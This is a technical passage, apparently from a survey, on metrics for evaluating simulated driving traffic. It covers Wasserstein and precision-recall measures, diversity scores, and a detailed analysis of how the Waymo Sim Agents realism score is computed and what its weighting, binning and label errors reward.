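The search cut collisions by almost nine-tenths and lowered both path errors, but it nearly doubled the curvature divergence. Histograms showed that this was because the policy was now making too few right turns. minSADE did not reflect the problem because one good rollout is enough to give a low error. Igl and colleagues fixed it by having a separate network choose each vehicle's route at the start, so the search could not change it.

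The repair was less complete on the public Waymo dataset, where the curvature divergence was 1.32 for the plain clone, 5.84 with search, and 2.82 with search and a route chosen first. The last figure has a standard error of 1.13, so its difference from the plain clone may be due to chance. The measure also pools all the junctions, so a right turn at the wrong junction counts as much as one at the correct junction. It covers only which way vehicles went, not speed or giving way, and collisions and time off the road need to be reported separately.

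### Speed, jerk and likelihood in *BITS*

Xu, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA (2022) used the Wasserstein distance in *BITS*. Their policy picks a nearby goal, steers towards it, and rejects actions that it predicts will cause a collision or take it off the road. They ran it for 20 seconds in 100 scenes from each of two datasets, Lyft Level 5 and nuScenes, and put speed and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) into 20-bin histograms. They then divided the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and recorded histograms by a constant, so the results are no longer in metres per second.

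Those distances are weak evidence of whether the vehicles drove competently. On nuScenes, TPP, an adapted trajectory predictor, matched human jerk most closely (a distance of 4.61), but a third of its vehicles collided. *BITS* had a jerk distance of 13.20 and a collision rate of 5.7%. On the Lyft data, *BITS* had the worst speed match of any policy tested and the fewest collisions. Matching the collision rate in the Lyft log would also have been a poor goal, because the recorded vehicles "collided" 17% of the time, mostly due to badly placed bounding boxes.

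Xu and colleagues also tried a learned measure. They trained a network on the logs to predict where a vehicle would be over the next two seconds, then calculated the probability it assigned to the places where simulated vehicles went. When they added increasing amounts of noise to recorded drives, this likelihood fell steadily, as it should. On nuScenes, *BITS* scored 0.276, against 0.155 to 0.176 for three other policies.

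The recorded drives scored 0.275, slightly less than *BITS*, which shows that this measure isn't a divergence. It gives a higher score when a vehicle goes where the network predicts, so a policy that always took the most predictable path could outscore the humans it was supposed to imitate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of network and its training data probably bias the measure. The network also resembles the part of *BITS* that picks goals, which may have given *BITS* an advantage. *BITS* had no such lead on the Lyft data, where it scored 0.131, compared with 0.135 for TPP and 0.142 for the recorded drives.

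### Separating realism from coverage

A single divergence doesn't show which way a policy has failed. It may be doing things that people don't do, or failing to do things that they do. Researchers who evaluate image generators split these into two numbers:

- precision: the share of simulated samples that fall within the range of the real ones
- recall: the share of real samples that fall within the range of the simulated ones

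In the three-bin example, the policy's precision is 1, because humans also drive at every speed it produces. Its recall is 0.95, because 5% of humans drive at a speed it never produces. Together, these values describe the fault better than any of the divergences. But a policy with the proportions reversed, (0.05, 0.25, 0.70), would score 1 on both, because it covers the same three speeds and neither measure accounts for how often each speed occurs.

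Real drives have many features, so their range has to be estimated. The common method draws a sphere around each real sample, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour, and treats all the spheres together as the range. An outlier's neighbours are distant, so its sphere is huge, and bad samples can fall inside it and count as realistic. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) documents this and other faults and proposes two replacements. Density counts how many real samples' spheres each generated sample falls into, so regions with many real samples count for more. Coverage is the share of real samples whose spheres contain at least one generated sample.

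Fauth brought these measures to traffic simulation. Most of his results use a graded version of precision and recall. A simulated drive's closeness to a real one falls from 1 when they coincide to 0 at a set radius *R*, and its chance of being within the real range is

1 − Π (1 − closeness)

with the product taken over all the real drives. Precision is the average of this over the simulated drives, and recall is the same calculation with the two groups exchanged. He described each drive by the lowest and highest values of ten features, including speed, distance to the nearest object and whether it collided, and tested seven simulation methods on 200 scenes.

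Separating precision from recall made some faults easier to diagnose. In one crude method, every vehicle kept its speed and heading. Halving those speeds raised precision from 0.16 to 0.29, because fewer vehicles crashed or left the road, but lowered recall from 0.11 to 0.09. The realism score rose despite the drop in recall. *SMART*, a learned model that builds each path from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, had a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.69 after full training. When Fauth stopped its training at about 80%, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.71. He suggests that further training made the model's behaviour more accurate but less varied, though the differences are small.

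Fauth compared the new measures with the realism score using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the methods identically and −1 when the orders are reversed. Precision and recall each had a correlation of 0.714 with the realism score, meaning that each put 18 of the 21 pairs of methods in the same order as the realism score did. A version of recall that compares each recorded drive only with simulated drives of the same vehicle in the same scene had a correlation of 0.905, or 20 of the 21 pairs. The closer agreement makes sense because the realism score also works scene by scene.

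This agreement isn't strong evidence that either measure is right. The seven methods ranged from vehicles that never turn to a leading learned model, and most sensible measures would put those in roughly the same order. Both measures also used the same features, including errors in the log. Some recorded vehicles appear to collide because of faulty labels, so simulated vehicles that really collide can look realistic. Using 100 scenes instead of 200 or 430 usually raised the scores, typically by up to 0.1. *Position* (2025) ran simple sanity checks on measures of this kind for generative models, and every measure failed many of them.

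### Diversity without a human reference

Several recent studies measure only how much a policy's rollouts differ from one another. *BITS* mapped where vehicles went in five runs of the same scene and computed the Wasserstein distance between each pair of maps. *ECoSim* (2026) builds a density map from 32 rollouts to estimate how widely they spread. Neither method needs a log, but without one there is no way to tell how much diversity is right. In the *BITS* results, the recorded data had a diversity of zero because each scene happened only once.

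More spread can also mean worse driving. *OccSim* points out that simulations that break down score higher on diversity because randomly scattered vehicles end up far apart. Chen and colleagues had already argued that diversity is worth comparing only between samples of similar realism.

Hwang and colleagues designed their tests around that condition. Their measure, cross-pair diversity, calculates the root-mean-square distance between the positions of the same road users at the same moments in two rollouts of the same scene. It scales the distances separately for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, then averages over all pairs and scenes.

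Hwang and colleagues found that training for realism had been making traffic models less diverse. Four methods that fine-tune *SMART* raised its realism score from 0.7807 to between 0.7842 and 0.7854, but all four lowered its diversity, from 0.1655 to between 0.1420 and 0.1585. Their own model, *Flow-ERD*, was built on a different base model and scored 0.7876 for realism and 0.1684 for diversity. When they added a reward for variety to counter the tendency towards common behaviour, diversity rose to 0.1828 and realism fell only slightly, to 0.7869.

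The reward changes the policy's target from the human distribution *p* to *p* raised to a power slightly below 1 (0.99 here) and rescaled. This shifts a little probability from common behaviour to rare behaviour, so a perfectly trained policy would be more varied than human drivers. Training normally produces too little variety, however, so aiming for slightly too much may bring the policy closer to human driving.

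Hwang and colleagues also checked that the added variety wasn't just bad driving. Bad driving can raise diversity, since a version of their model that let cars slide sideways had the highest diversity of all, 0.2046. They therefore recalculated diversity, setting the contribution to zero for any vehicle that collided, or that left or entered the road during the rollout. Over 90% of the gain from a slightly stronger variety reward (a power of 0.98) remained. In one scene, *SMART* sent nearly all its rollouts straight ahead, while *Flow-ERD* with the variety reward also produced occasional U-turns. It is unknown whether human drivers would make U-turns there as often.

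## How does the Waymo benchmark compute its realism score?

The benchmark computes its realism score from likelihoods, which measure how probable the recorded behaviour is given the policy's rollouts. The organisers note on the challenge's official page, Waymo's *Sim Agents*, that each scene has only one recorded future, which isn't enough to build a human distribution to compare with the policy's. Pooling many scenes would provide a human distribution, but Montali and colleagues found that dataset-wide comparisons had limited sensitivity in their experiments.

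Likelihood needs only one recorded future per scene, because it can be averaged over many scenes. If q(x) is the probability that the policy gave to the future that happened, then

average of −ln q(x) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

Here P is the human distribution, Q is the policy's, and H(P) is the entropy of human behaviour, a measure of how unpredictable people are. No policy can change H(P), so the average penalty is lowest when the policy matches people exactly. At the junction where 60% of drivers go through a yellow light and 40% stop, a policy with the same split averages 0.67 nats, while one that goes 80% of the time averages 0.78. A policy that always goes gets an infinite penalty if any driver stops.

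Nobody can calculate this probability directly for a whole scene. One future can contain 40,960 numbers, because it includes a three-dimensional position and a heading for up to 128 road users at each of 80 steps. Many policies can also generate futures but cannot calculate the probability of a given one. Montali and colleagues therefore reduced each future to a few features, such as speed, and estimated the probabilities from rollouts.

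### What entrants submit

For each scene, entrants receive 1.1 seconds of history, a map and the traffic signals. They must simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, covering every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian present at the end of that history, including the Waymo car. Each simulation, or rollout, is joint, meaning it contains one future for the whole scene.

Entrants upload only positions and headings, and they can use any motion model or none. Road users keep their starting size, and the benchmark leaves those who arrive later out of both the simulation and the log. Waymo keeps the test futures secret and allows three test submissions every 30 days. It evaluates 44,520 of the 44,920 test scenes, leaving out some with missing maps or mismatched object counts. *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) explains that the realism score decides the ranking and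 minADE only breaks ties.

The simulation must run in closed loop. The policy for the Waymo car must also be separate from the one for the other road users, so that Waymo could swap in a new version of its driving software. The organisers can't tell from the uploaded paths whether an entrant followed these rules, so they read the entrants' reports. MTR+++, the runner-up in 2023, planned only once every two seconds and did not separate the two policies. The rules in the 2024 edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents* require a new prediction at least once a second.

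### From rollouts to a score

The calculation has six steps:

1. Compute each feature for each road user at every step, in the log and in all 32 rollouts.
2. For each road user and feature, put the simulated values from all rollouts and all steps into one histogram. That makes up to 2,560 values (32 × 80).
3. Look up the probability of each recorded value in that histogram.
4. Take the geometric mean of those probabilities over the steps for which the log has valid data.
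5. Average the results over the road users in the scene, then over scenes.
6. Multiply each feature's average by its weight and add them up.

For one road user and one feature, step 4 gives

m = exp((1/*T*) Σₜ ln q(fₜ))

where fₜ is the recorded value at step *t*, q(fₜ) is its probability in the histogram and *T* is the number of valid steps. If m̄ⱼ is the average of m for feature *j* and wⱼ is its weight, then

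realism score = Σⱼ wⱼ m̄ⱼ

Montali and colleagues print a version of the formula that also divides by the number of features. The extra division must be a mistake, because it would cap the score at about 0.11.

Waymo's official page describes a separate histogram for each step, but Montali and colleagues pool the steps to avoid penalising a policy for doing the same things as the human at slightly different times. Their published results fit the pooled version, since a policy that copied the log would score close to 1 on every feature if each step had its own histogram.

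Step 5 covers only some of the simulated road users. *ECoSim* describes the step as an average over target road users, which the benchmark designates in each scene. One 2023 entry, CAD, took advantage of this by moving the other road users at constant velocity.

The order of operations also matters. If two road users have likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating gives 0.3. Cornelisse (2026) found this second calculation, which is an error, in PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator with its own version of the score. Averaging plain likelihoods also weakens the guarantee that a policy scores best by matching people. On a yes/no feature, it favours a policy that always makes the more common choice, as does scoring simple agreement with the recorded drive.

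### One feature by hand

Suppose a policy drives one car in four rollouts of five steps each, which gives 20 simulated speeds. The log has five.

| | 0–5 m/s | 5–10 m/s | 10–15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated speeds | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Probability after smoothing | 0.202 | 0.596 | 0.202 |
| Recorded speeds | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Smoothing adds 0.1 to each count, the value that Montali and colleagues use, so the middle bin has a probability of 12.1/20.3. The car's result for speed is the geometric mean of the five recorded values' probabilities:

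(0.596³ × 0.202²)^(1/5) = 0.39

The result would be the same whether the human sped up or slowed down, because the histogram doesn't record when each speed occurred. If the policy's four fast speeds had been slow instead, the fast bin would be empty. Smoothing would give that bin a probability of 0.005, and the result would drop to 0.09.

Collisions and road departures are scored differently because each rollout gives a single yes or no for each. If the car collides in two of 32 rollouts and the human did not collide, the likelihood is 30/32, or 0.94, before smoothing. If the human did collide, the likelihood is 2/32, or 0.06.

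### Features and weights

The original score had nine features, and Waymo added red-light violations in 2025.

| Feature | What it measures | Weight, 2023 | Weight, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Motion* | | | |
| Linear speed | Distance moved per unit of time | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear acceleration | Change in speed between steps | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Angular speed | Change in heading between steps | 0.09 | 0.05 |
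| Angular acceleration | Change in angular speed between steps | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| *Interaction* | | | |
| Distance to nearest object | Gap between outlines, negative if they overlap | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Collision | Whether the road user ever overlaps another | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Time to collision | Seconds until it would hit the one it is following, at constant speeds | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| *Map* | | | |
| Distance to road edge | Negative on the road, positive off it | 0.09 | 0.05 |
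| Road departure | Whether it ever leaves the drivable area | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Red-light violation | Whether a vehicle passes a red light | – | 0.05 |

For 2023, Montali and colleagues state only that collisions and road departures have twice the weight of the other features. The weights in the table reproduce their published scores and add up to 0.99, so a policy with a likelihood of 1 on every feature would have scored 0.99.

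*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* gives the 2025 weights. Applying them to the results of its model, *SMART-R1*, on each feature reproduces the model's score. The weights also match those in Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, which gives 25% each for collisions and road departures. The "doubled" and "25%" figures therefore describe different versions of the score. Cornelisse mentions only one notable difference in the 2024 version, the lack of a traffic-light feature, which suggests that the heavier weights were already in place that year.

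Collisions and road departures together rose from 36% to 50% of the score, while the four motion features fell from 36% to 20%. Montali and colleagues gave the two events extra weight to promote safety. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) instead justifies the extra weight as realistic, because human drivers almost never collide or leave the road. That paper still describes the nine features and doubled weights of 2023, so a recent paper may not describe the newer weights.

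### The 2023 results

The table shows the likelihoods for five policies in order of realism score, from a random policy to the logged oracle, a pseudo-policy that copies the recorded future 32 times.

| Feature | Random | Constant velocity | MTR+++ | MVTE | Logged oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear speed | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.414 | 0.445 | 0.561 |
| Linear acceleration | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.222 | 0.330 |
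| Angular speed | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.484 | 0.535 | 0.563 |
| Angular acceleration | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.436 | 0.481 | 0.489 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.347 | 0.383 | 0.485 |
| Collision | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.861 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Time to collision | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.881 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.178 | 0.454 | 0.654 | 0.664 | 0.713 |
| Road departure | 0.287 | 0.455 | 0.895 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
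| **Realism score** | **0.155** | **0.287** | **0.608** | **0.645** | **0.722** |

The random policy puts the road users at almost the same spot beside the Waymo car, so they all collide in every rollout. Even so, its likelihood for time to collision is 0.734, not far below the oracle's 0.881. Most road users probably aren't following anyone at a given moment, so this feature does little to separate good policies from bad ones.

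The constant-velocity policy does worse than the random one on both turning features. It never turns, so all its values fall in one bin, and any recorded value in another bin gets almost no probability. Adding random noise to this policy raised its realism score from 0.287 to 0.324. With replanning every tenth of a second, the Wayformer policy also scored higher when it sampled different rollouts (0.421) than when it repeated its most likely one (0.338).

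MVTE won the 2023 competition. It came within 2% of the oracle on angular acceleration, but its overall score was 0.077 below the oracle's. Collisions and road departures account for nearly half of that gap. Montali and colleagues see the most room for improvement in collisions and in distance to the nearest object.

### Why a perfect copy scores less than 1

In the worked example, an oracle would repeat the recorded speeds in all four rollouts, giving 12 medium speeds and eight fast ones. The probabilities are then about 0.6 and 0.4, and the result is

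(0.6³ × 0.4²)^(1/5) = 0.51

The copy is exact, but the histogram doesn't record when each speed occurred, so it splits the probability between the fast and medium speeds at every step.

More generally, let P now be the distribution of one road user's recorded values over the eight seconds, and Q the policy's histogram. Then

m = exp(−H(P) − KL(P‖Q))

Apart from the effect of smoothing, the oracle's KL divergence is zero, so it scores exp(−H(P)), the highest score any policy can get on a given feature for a given road user. This is 1 for a parked car's speed, which stays in one bin, and 0.1 for the speed of a car that spends equal time in each of ten bins. Collisions and road departures have only one recorded value each, so H(P) is zero and the oracle scores 1.

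Montali and colleagues call 0.722 a practical upper bound because the oracle has access to the test data. A policy that matched the full range of human choices would score lower, since in some rollouts it would make choices that the recorded driver didn't make.

### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Waymo has changed the calculation several times. The final results of the 2023 competition use the original version, V0, which Waymo keeps on a separate leaderboard, *Sim Agents (v0)*. In December 2023, V1 introduced more accurate checks for collisions and road departures, which raised most entries' scores. The table above uses V1, so its results differ from the competition's final results.

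In March 2024, Waymo made four more changes:

- smoother estimates of speed and acceleration
- collision checks that treat road users as capsules, with rounded ends, instead of boxes
- better detection of road departures around overpasses
- recalibrated histogram bins

The 2025 version of the benchmark added red-light violations to the score and measured time to collision only for vehicles. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* still used that version in 2026.

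Changing the bins can change a score a great deal, even if the policy drives the same way. Merging the medium and fast bins in the worked example would put all five recorded speeds in a bin with a probability of 0.80, raising the car's result from 0.39 to 0.80.

The weights also affect the score substantially. With the 2025 weights, MVTE's 2023 likelihoods would give a realism score of about 0.74 instead of 0.645, assuming a red-light likelihood of 0.98, similar to most later entries. The oracle's score would rise from 0.722 to 0.82 with a red-light likelihood of 1. Much of the apparent progress since 2023 could therefore come from changes in the scoring.

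Scores computed under different years' rules can't be compared, either overall or for individual features. *SMART-R1* scored 0.7858 under the 2025 rules, which is higher than the 2023 oracle but doesn't mean that it beat a perfect copy of the log. Its likelihood for angular acceleration is 0.661, well above the 2023 oracle's 0.489, yet its likelihood for speed is 0.387, below MVTE's 0.445. To compare fairly with the older model *SMART*, *SMART-R1* re-evaluated it under the 2025 rules.

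Independent versions of the score differ from Waymo's in other ways too. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* gives the simulated road users their recorded destinations, which Waymo's entrants are not given. It lists a score of 0.832 for copies of the recorded logs on 229 scenes chosen to be free of labelling errors, and 0.737 for a self-play policy. After Cornelisse corrected the order of averaging, the weights and the time-to-collision filter, she reported a self-play score of about 0.67.

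## What does a high realism score reward, and what does it miss?

Half of the current realism score comes from two yes-or-no features, collisions and road departures. To score well, a policy must match the log on both for nearly every road user. Cornelisse examined what this weighting rewards by altering copies of recorded drives and scoring them in the simulator PufferDrive.

### One collision or many

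Cornelisse used scenes whose logs contained no collisions or road departures. In these scenes, 32 copies of each log, used as rollouts, scored 0.820, and a random policy scored 0.454. She then marked collisions in the copies without changing how anyone moved. Marking one collision in each of the 32 rollouts cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but marking many collisions in a single rollout barely changed the original score.

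The weights explain both results. For collisions, the score records only whether a road user collided at any point in a rollout. If all 32 rollouts contain a collision and the human had none, the likelihood is close to zero and the policy loses nearly all of the feature's 0.25 weight. If only one rollout contains a collision, the likelihood is 31/32 and the policy loses about 0.008, whether the car touches another for a tenth of a second or keeps hitting things for eight seconds. A high-speed crash in one rollout lowers the score less than light scrapes in two. Road departures are scored the same way.

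### Errors in the recordings

Matching the log is a good aim only if the log is right. Cornelisse sampled 5,000 training scenes and found that 4.2% of the logged trajectories of road users marked for prediction contained a collision and 16.3% contained a road departure. The tracks of these road users are supposed to be cleaner than the others in the dataset.

She considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors. If 4.2% of nine-second recordings contained a real crash, the average driver would crash every three or four minutes. The road departures have more varied causes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, point to sensor noise and to incomplete maps, on which a car entering a car park appears to cross the edge of the road, so real driving is wrongly labelled as a road departure.

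The rate of collisions and road departures in recorded driving logs depends on which road users are counted and whether the rate is per road user or per scene. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* checked all moving road users in the logs and found collisions for 0.56% of them and road departures for 1.59%. Because a scene has many road users, 5.2% of scenes contained a collision and 14.4% a road departure.

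Wang and colleagues show how one such error affects the score. In one scene, noise made a human-driven vehicle appear to hit the edge of the road. They compared a model trained only by imitation with a version they trained further by reinforcement learning to avoid collisions and road departures.

| Policy | Road departures | Likelihood for road departure | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.7% | 0.771 | 0.700 |
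| With reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 0.176 | 0.550 |

The difference in this feature's likelihood, multiplied by its weight of 0.25, is 0.149, which accounts for almost the entire gap of 0.150. Wang and colleagues looked through the validation set by hand and estimate that about 6% of scenes have this problem.

### A policy that copies people but never crashes

Cornelisse then combined these effects in one test on 5,000 training scenes. One policy copied the logs exactly. Another, which she calls superhuman, made the same movements, but she set all its collision and road-departure indicators to zero. The superhuman policy scored only 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on Waymo's leaderboard.

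The result shows a real flaw, but 0.72 probably overstates it. Under Waymo's formula, a copy that never collides or leaves the road should lose about 0.25 for each road user whose log contains one of those events. With Cornelisse's error rates, the average loss is

0.25 × 0.042 + 0.25 × 0.163 = 0.051

She doesn't give the exact copy's score on these scenes. If it was about 0.82, as on the clean scenes, the superhuman policy should have scored about 0.77.

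The order of averaging may explain the difference, if Cornelisse ran the test before she corrected that error in PufferDrive. Suppose a scene has four road users and the log wrongly shows one of them colliding. For a policy that never collides, the average of the four likelihoods is about 0.75. Averaging their logarithms first gives 0.24, so one bad label sharply lowers the score for the whole scene. The ranking is also approximate, because it compares a PufferDrive score on training scenes with Waymo's own scores on test scenes. Still, even 0.77 would be below the leading models, which is odd for a policy whose movements are all human.

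### Why averaging favours the common outcome

To score well on this test, a policy that can't tell which logs contain a collision should crash less often than road users do in the logs, because the benchmark turns log-likelihoods back into likelihoods before averaging them over road users.

Suppose 5% of otherwise identical scenes contain a collision, and a policy collides with probability *q* in all of them. Its likelihood is 1 − *q* in the 95% of scenes without a collision and *q* in the rest, so the average is

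0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.05*q* = 0.95 − 0.9*q*

The score is highest, at 0.95, when the policy never collides (*q* = 0). A policy that matches the recorded 5% collision rate earns only 0.905. For any event that happens less than half the time, a policy likewise scores highest by never producing it.

A score that averaged the logarithms would favour matching the recorded human drivers. The table shows the average penalty under that score, −ln(likelihood), with 32 rollouts and the benchmark's smoothing. Without smoothing, the policy that never collides would have an infinite penalty.

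| Policy | Average likelihood (higher is better) | Average log penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Never collides | 0.95 | 0.29 nats |
| Collides in 5% of rollouts in every scene | 0.905 | 0.22 nats |
| Collides only where the log does | 1 | 0 nats |

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Scoring by the logarithm of the likelihood is proper, unlike scoring by the likelihood itself.

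The last row of the table explains Cornelisse's result. Her copying policy is given the recorded future, so it collides in exactly the scenes where the log does, and a policy that never collides must score lower. A real policy is given only the first 1.1 seconds and the map. Unless these make a collision label more likely than not, it scores highest by never colliding.

Some labelling errors are predictable, however. A car turning towards an unmapped car park will probably be labelled as leaving the road, and two boxes that overlap at the start will probably still overlap a moment later. A model trained on the logs can learn these patterns and raise its realism score by reproducing them, even though they are not human behaviour.

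Another experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this account. They generated extra rollouts and kept the safest, which cut road departures from 15.3% to 5.2%, far below the 16.3% that Cornelisse counted in the logs, though the samples and checks differ. The score rose from 0.724 to 0.758, and its map component from 0.840 to 0.864. A score that rewarded matching the log's rate should have fallen. Safer driving raised the score overall, although it lowered the score in the scene with the bad label.

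### Forced collisions

In a different competition, Waymo's 2025 Scenario Generation Challenge, Fauth did score higher by adding collisions. Entrants had to choose where road users start as well as how they move. His team entered a mostly rule-based system with fewer than 7,100 adjustable parameters.

Fauth noticed that logs with more pedestrians also contained more collisions, which he attributes to sensor noise and labelling errors. The team therefore added a rule that made every second pedestrian collide in scenes with more than four. On 430 validation scenes with one rollout each, this raised the score from 0.616 to 0.624. The entry came third with 0.6185, ahead of a learned model with 4.6 million parameters that scored 0.6030. The forced collisions probably didn't decide the placing, since the 0.008 gain was only about half that lead, and only four teams published results.

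The trick worked because this competition calculates the score differently. Simulated road users have no counterparts in the log, so the benchmark pools everyone in a scene and averages their log-likelihoods before exponentiating. This favours policies that match the collision rate within a scene. If two of 20 road users collide in the log, a policy in which 10% collide gets a collision likelihood of 0.72, while one without collisions gets 0.42, assuming the same smoothing as before.

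The same entry gained from matching how often logged road users are off the road. At first, it placed 40% of road users off the road in every scene. The score rose from 0.609 to 0.616 when a small network instead predicted the share from the scene. Many of those road users are parked cars, and Fauth found that the benchmark labeled them inconsistently, counting some as on the road and others as off it.

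### Braking at the wrong moment

The score also gives little weight to when a driver acts. Suppose a driver slows down for a pedestrian on a crossing and then speeds up again. A policy that slows down by the same amount three seconds later, after passing the crossing, produces the same speeds and accelerations in a different order. The histograms ignore order, so both drives score the same on the four motion features.

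The distance to the nearest object might reveal the mistake, but its bins are coarse. Fauth lists ten bins between −5 and 40 m, so each is 4.5 m wide. One runs from −0.5 to 4 m, so passing a pedestrian at 30 cm counts the same as passing at 3.5 m. Time to collision is measured only between a vehicle and whatever it is following, so it excludes someone crossing from the side.

Bin edges also create the opposite problem. Cornelisse found that tiny changes in a distance could make the likelihood jump, because the benchmark doesn't blend neighbouring bins. Gaps of 3.9 m and 4.1 m fall into different bins, although a pedestrian wouldn't notice the difference.

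Bad labels and lost timing can also combine to reward reckless driving. Cornelisse points out that if the log wrongly shows a collision in the first second, a policy that collides at every step can score higher than one that never collides, because only the colliding policy agrees with the log.

Ignoring order is meant to keep small differences in timing from lowering the score, but the histogram is the same whether a delay lasts half a second or five seconds. That difference matters more to someone on a crossing than the average speed does.

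### When the model doesn't control every car

In the benchmark, a single entrant's policies control all the traffic, including the Waymo car. If they make that car behave in ways the other simulated traffic can easily handle, the benchmark doesn't test how that traffic responds to other behavior. In practice, the car under test runs its own software, and the simulated traffic has to respond to it.

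*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making the Waymo car replay its recorded path while a model drove everyone else. In one scene, the recorded Waymo car had stopped at a junction when the light turned yellow. The model, when it controlled every car, sent the Waymo car through the junction instead. When the Waymo car replayed its recorded stop, the simulated car behind drove into it.

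They repeated the comparison on 4,393 validation scenes with three learned traffic models. They called a model "confused" in a scene if replaying the car lowered the realism score by more than 0.05, either with that car included in the score or with it left out.

| Model | Realism score | Scenes in which replay confused the model |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
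| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots but was confused twice as often, so a user who chose between them by realism score would get the worse test environment by this measure. SMART had the highest score and was hardly affected. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's result to its training on recorded situations, in which it never controlled the other vehicles. TrafficBots and GUMP had trained on simulations in which they controlled every road user.

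The researchers then retrained TrafficBots so that each road user had a 10% chance of following its log instead of the model. Confusion fell from 16.7% to 7.2% of scenes. The realism score also fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655, so anyone selecting models by score alone would have kept the original version.

The benchmark can also miss such failures because it scores only some of the road users in a scene. In a test of the Waymo car, the mistakes that matter most are those of road users that affect its driving. When Schofield and colleagues added these road users to the scoring, the original TrafficBots was confused in 24.8% of scenes.

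Replaying the recorded path is still an easy test, because the other drivers' recorded behaviour remains a valid response to it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) points out that most existing benchmarks, including Waymo's, never test a vehicle that departs from its recorded path.

### Safer traffic with a lower score

A policy can crash less than another and still score lower for realism. Cornelisse and colleagues compared a version of SMART with a self-play policy trained to stay close to human driving. SMART scored 0.755 and the self-play policy 0.725, although SMART collided more and reached its destination less often.

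Such results may come from bad labels, but a safer policy may also have lost the variety of human driving. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their model with a reinforcement-learning method called A2C, the collision rate fell from 12.4% to 7.5%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.724 to 0.703. The model's closest rollout was also further from the log, with minADE rising from 1.32 to 2.01 m. The researchers found that A2C had exaggerated the model's cautious behavior and concentrated its rollouts on too few outcomes. A different method that penalized straying from the original model cut the collision rate to 9.3% and raised the realism score slightly, to 0.728.

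*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* reports a larger fall. Its method, CRAFT, rates each of a traffic model's candidate movements and steers the model away from unsafe or illegal ones. The percentages in the table are shares of scenes.

| | Without CRAFT | With CRAFT | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 15.7% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Any traffic violation | 36.5% | 26.6% | 20.7% |
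| Realism score | 0.7647 | 0.7189 | – |
| ADE | 3.88 m | 3.55 m | – |
| minADE | 1.99 m | 3.34 m | – |

CRAFT brought collision and violation rates closer to those in the logs, and pooled speeds and turning rates also moved closer to those of human drivers, but the realism score fell. The paper argues that this happened because the score rewards matching individual logs, which often lack the reason for what a driver did. For example, a car may have braked for an obstacle that the recording car couldn't see.

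That may be part of the explanation, but the path errors suggest another cause. With CRAFT, the best of the 32 rollouts is barely closer to the log than the average one, so the rollouts must be very alike. Producing nearly the same future every time is a real flaw in a simulator, and the score correctly penalises it. Reporting collisions, variety and realism separately would show how much each contributed.

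### Training on the score

Researchers have begun to use the realism score as a training reward. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* trained SMART-R1 this way, in four stages:

1. Train SMART to predict recorded movements.
2. Continue with supervised training in closed loop, steering each rollout back towards the log.
3. Run the model, compute the official score and subtract 0.77. Reinforce what the model did if the result is positive and discourage it if negative, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.
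4. Repeat the supervised training, because reinforcement learning can make a model forget some of what it learned from the logs.

SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 and was first on the leaderboard when the team submitted it. The same base model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 0.7846. About three-quarters of the 0.0012 gain came from the collision and road-departure features, which have the most weight.

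The highest possible score varies from scene to scene, so mediocre driving could exceed the fixed threshold of 0.77 in a quiet scene, while even a perfect copy of human driving might fall below it in a complicated one.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, avoid this by comparing rollouts of the same scene. The score needs a whole set of rollouts, so on its own it gives one reward for the set without showing which of them helped. Their solution is to recompute it with each rollout left out. If S₋ᵢ is the score without rollout *i*, the reward for that rollout is

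rᵢ = (average of S₋ⱼ over all rollouts *j*) − S₋ᵢ

A rollout gets a positive reward if removing it lowers the score more than removing a typical rollout would, and a negative reward if it makes the set of rollouts less like the log.

On the full validation set, this raised the score from 0.7804 to 0.7830, each with a standard error of about 0.0003. When Ahmadi and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for avoiding collisions and road departures, the score fell to 0.7786, even though those two factors make up half of it. Training for safety therefore produced a different policy from training for the score.

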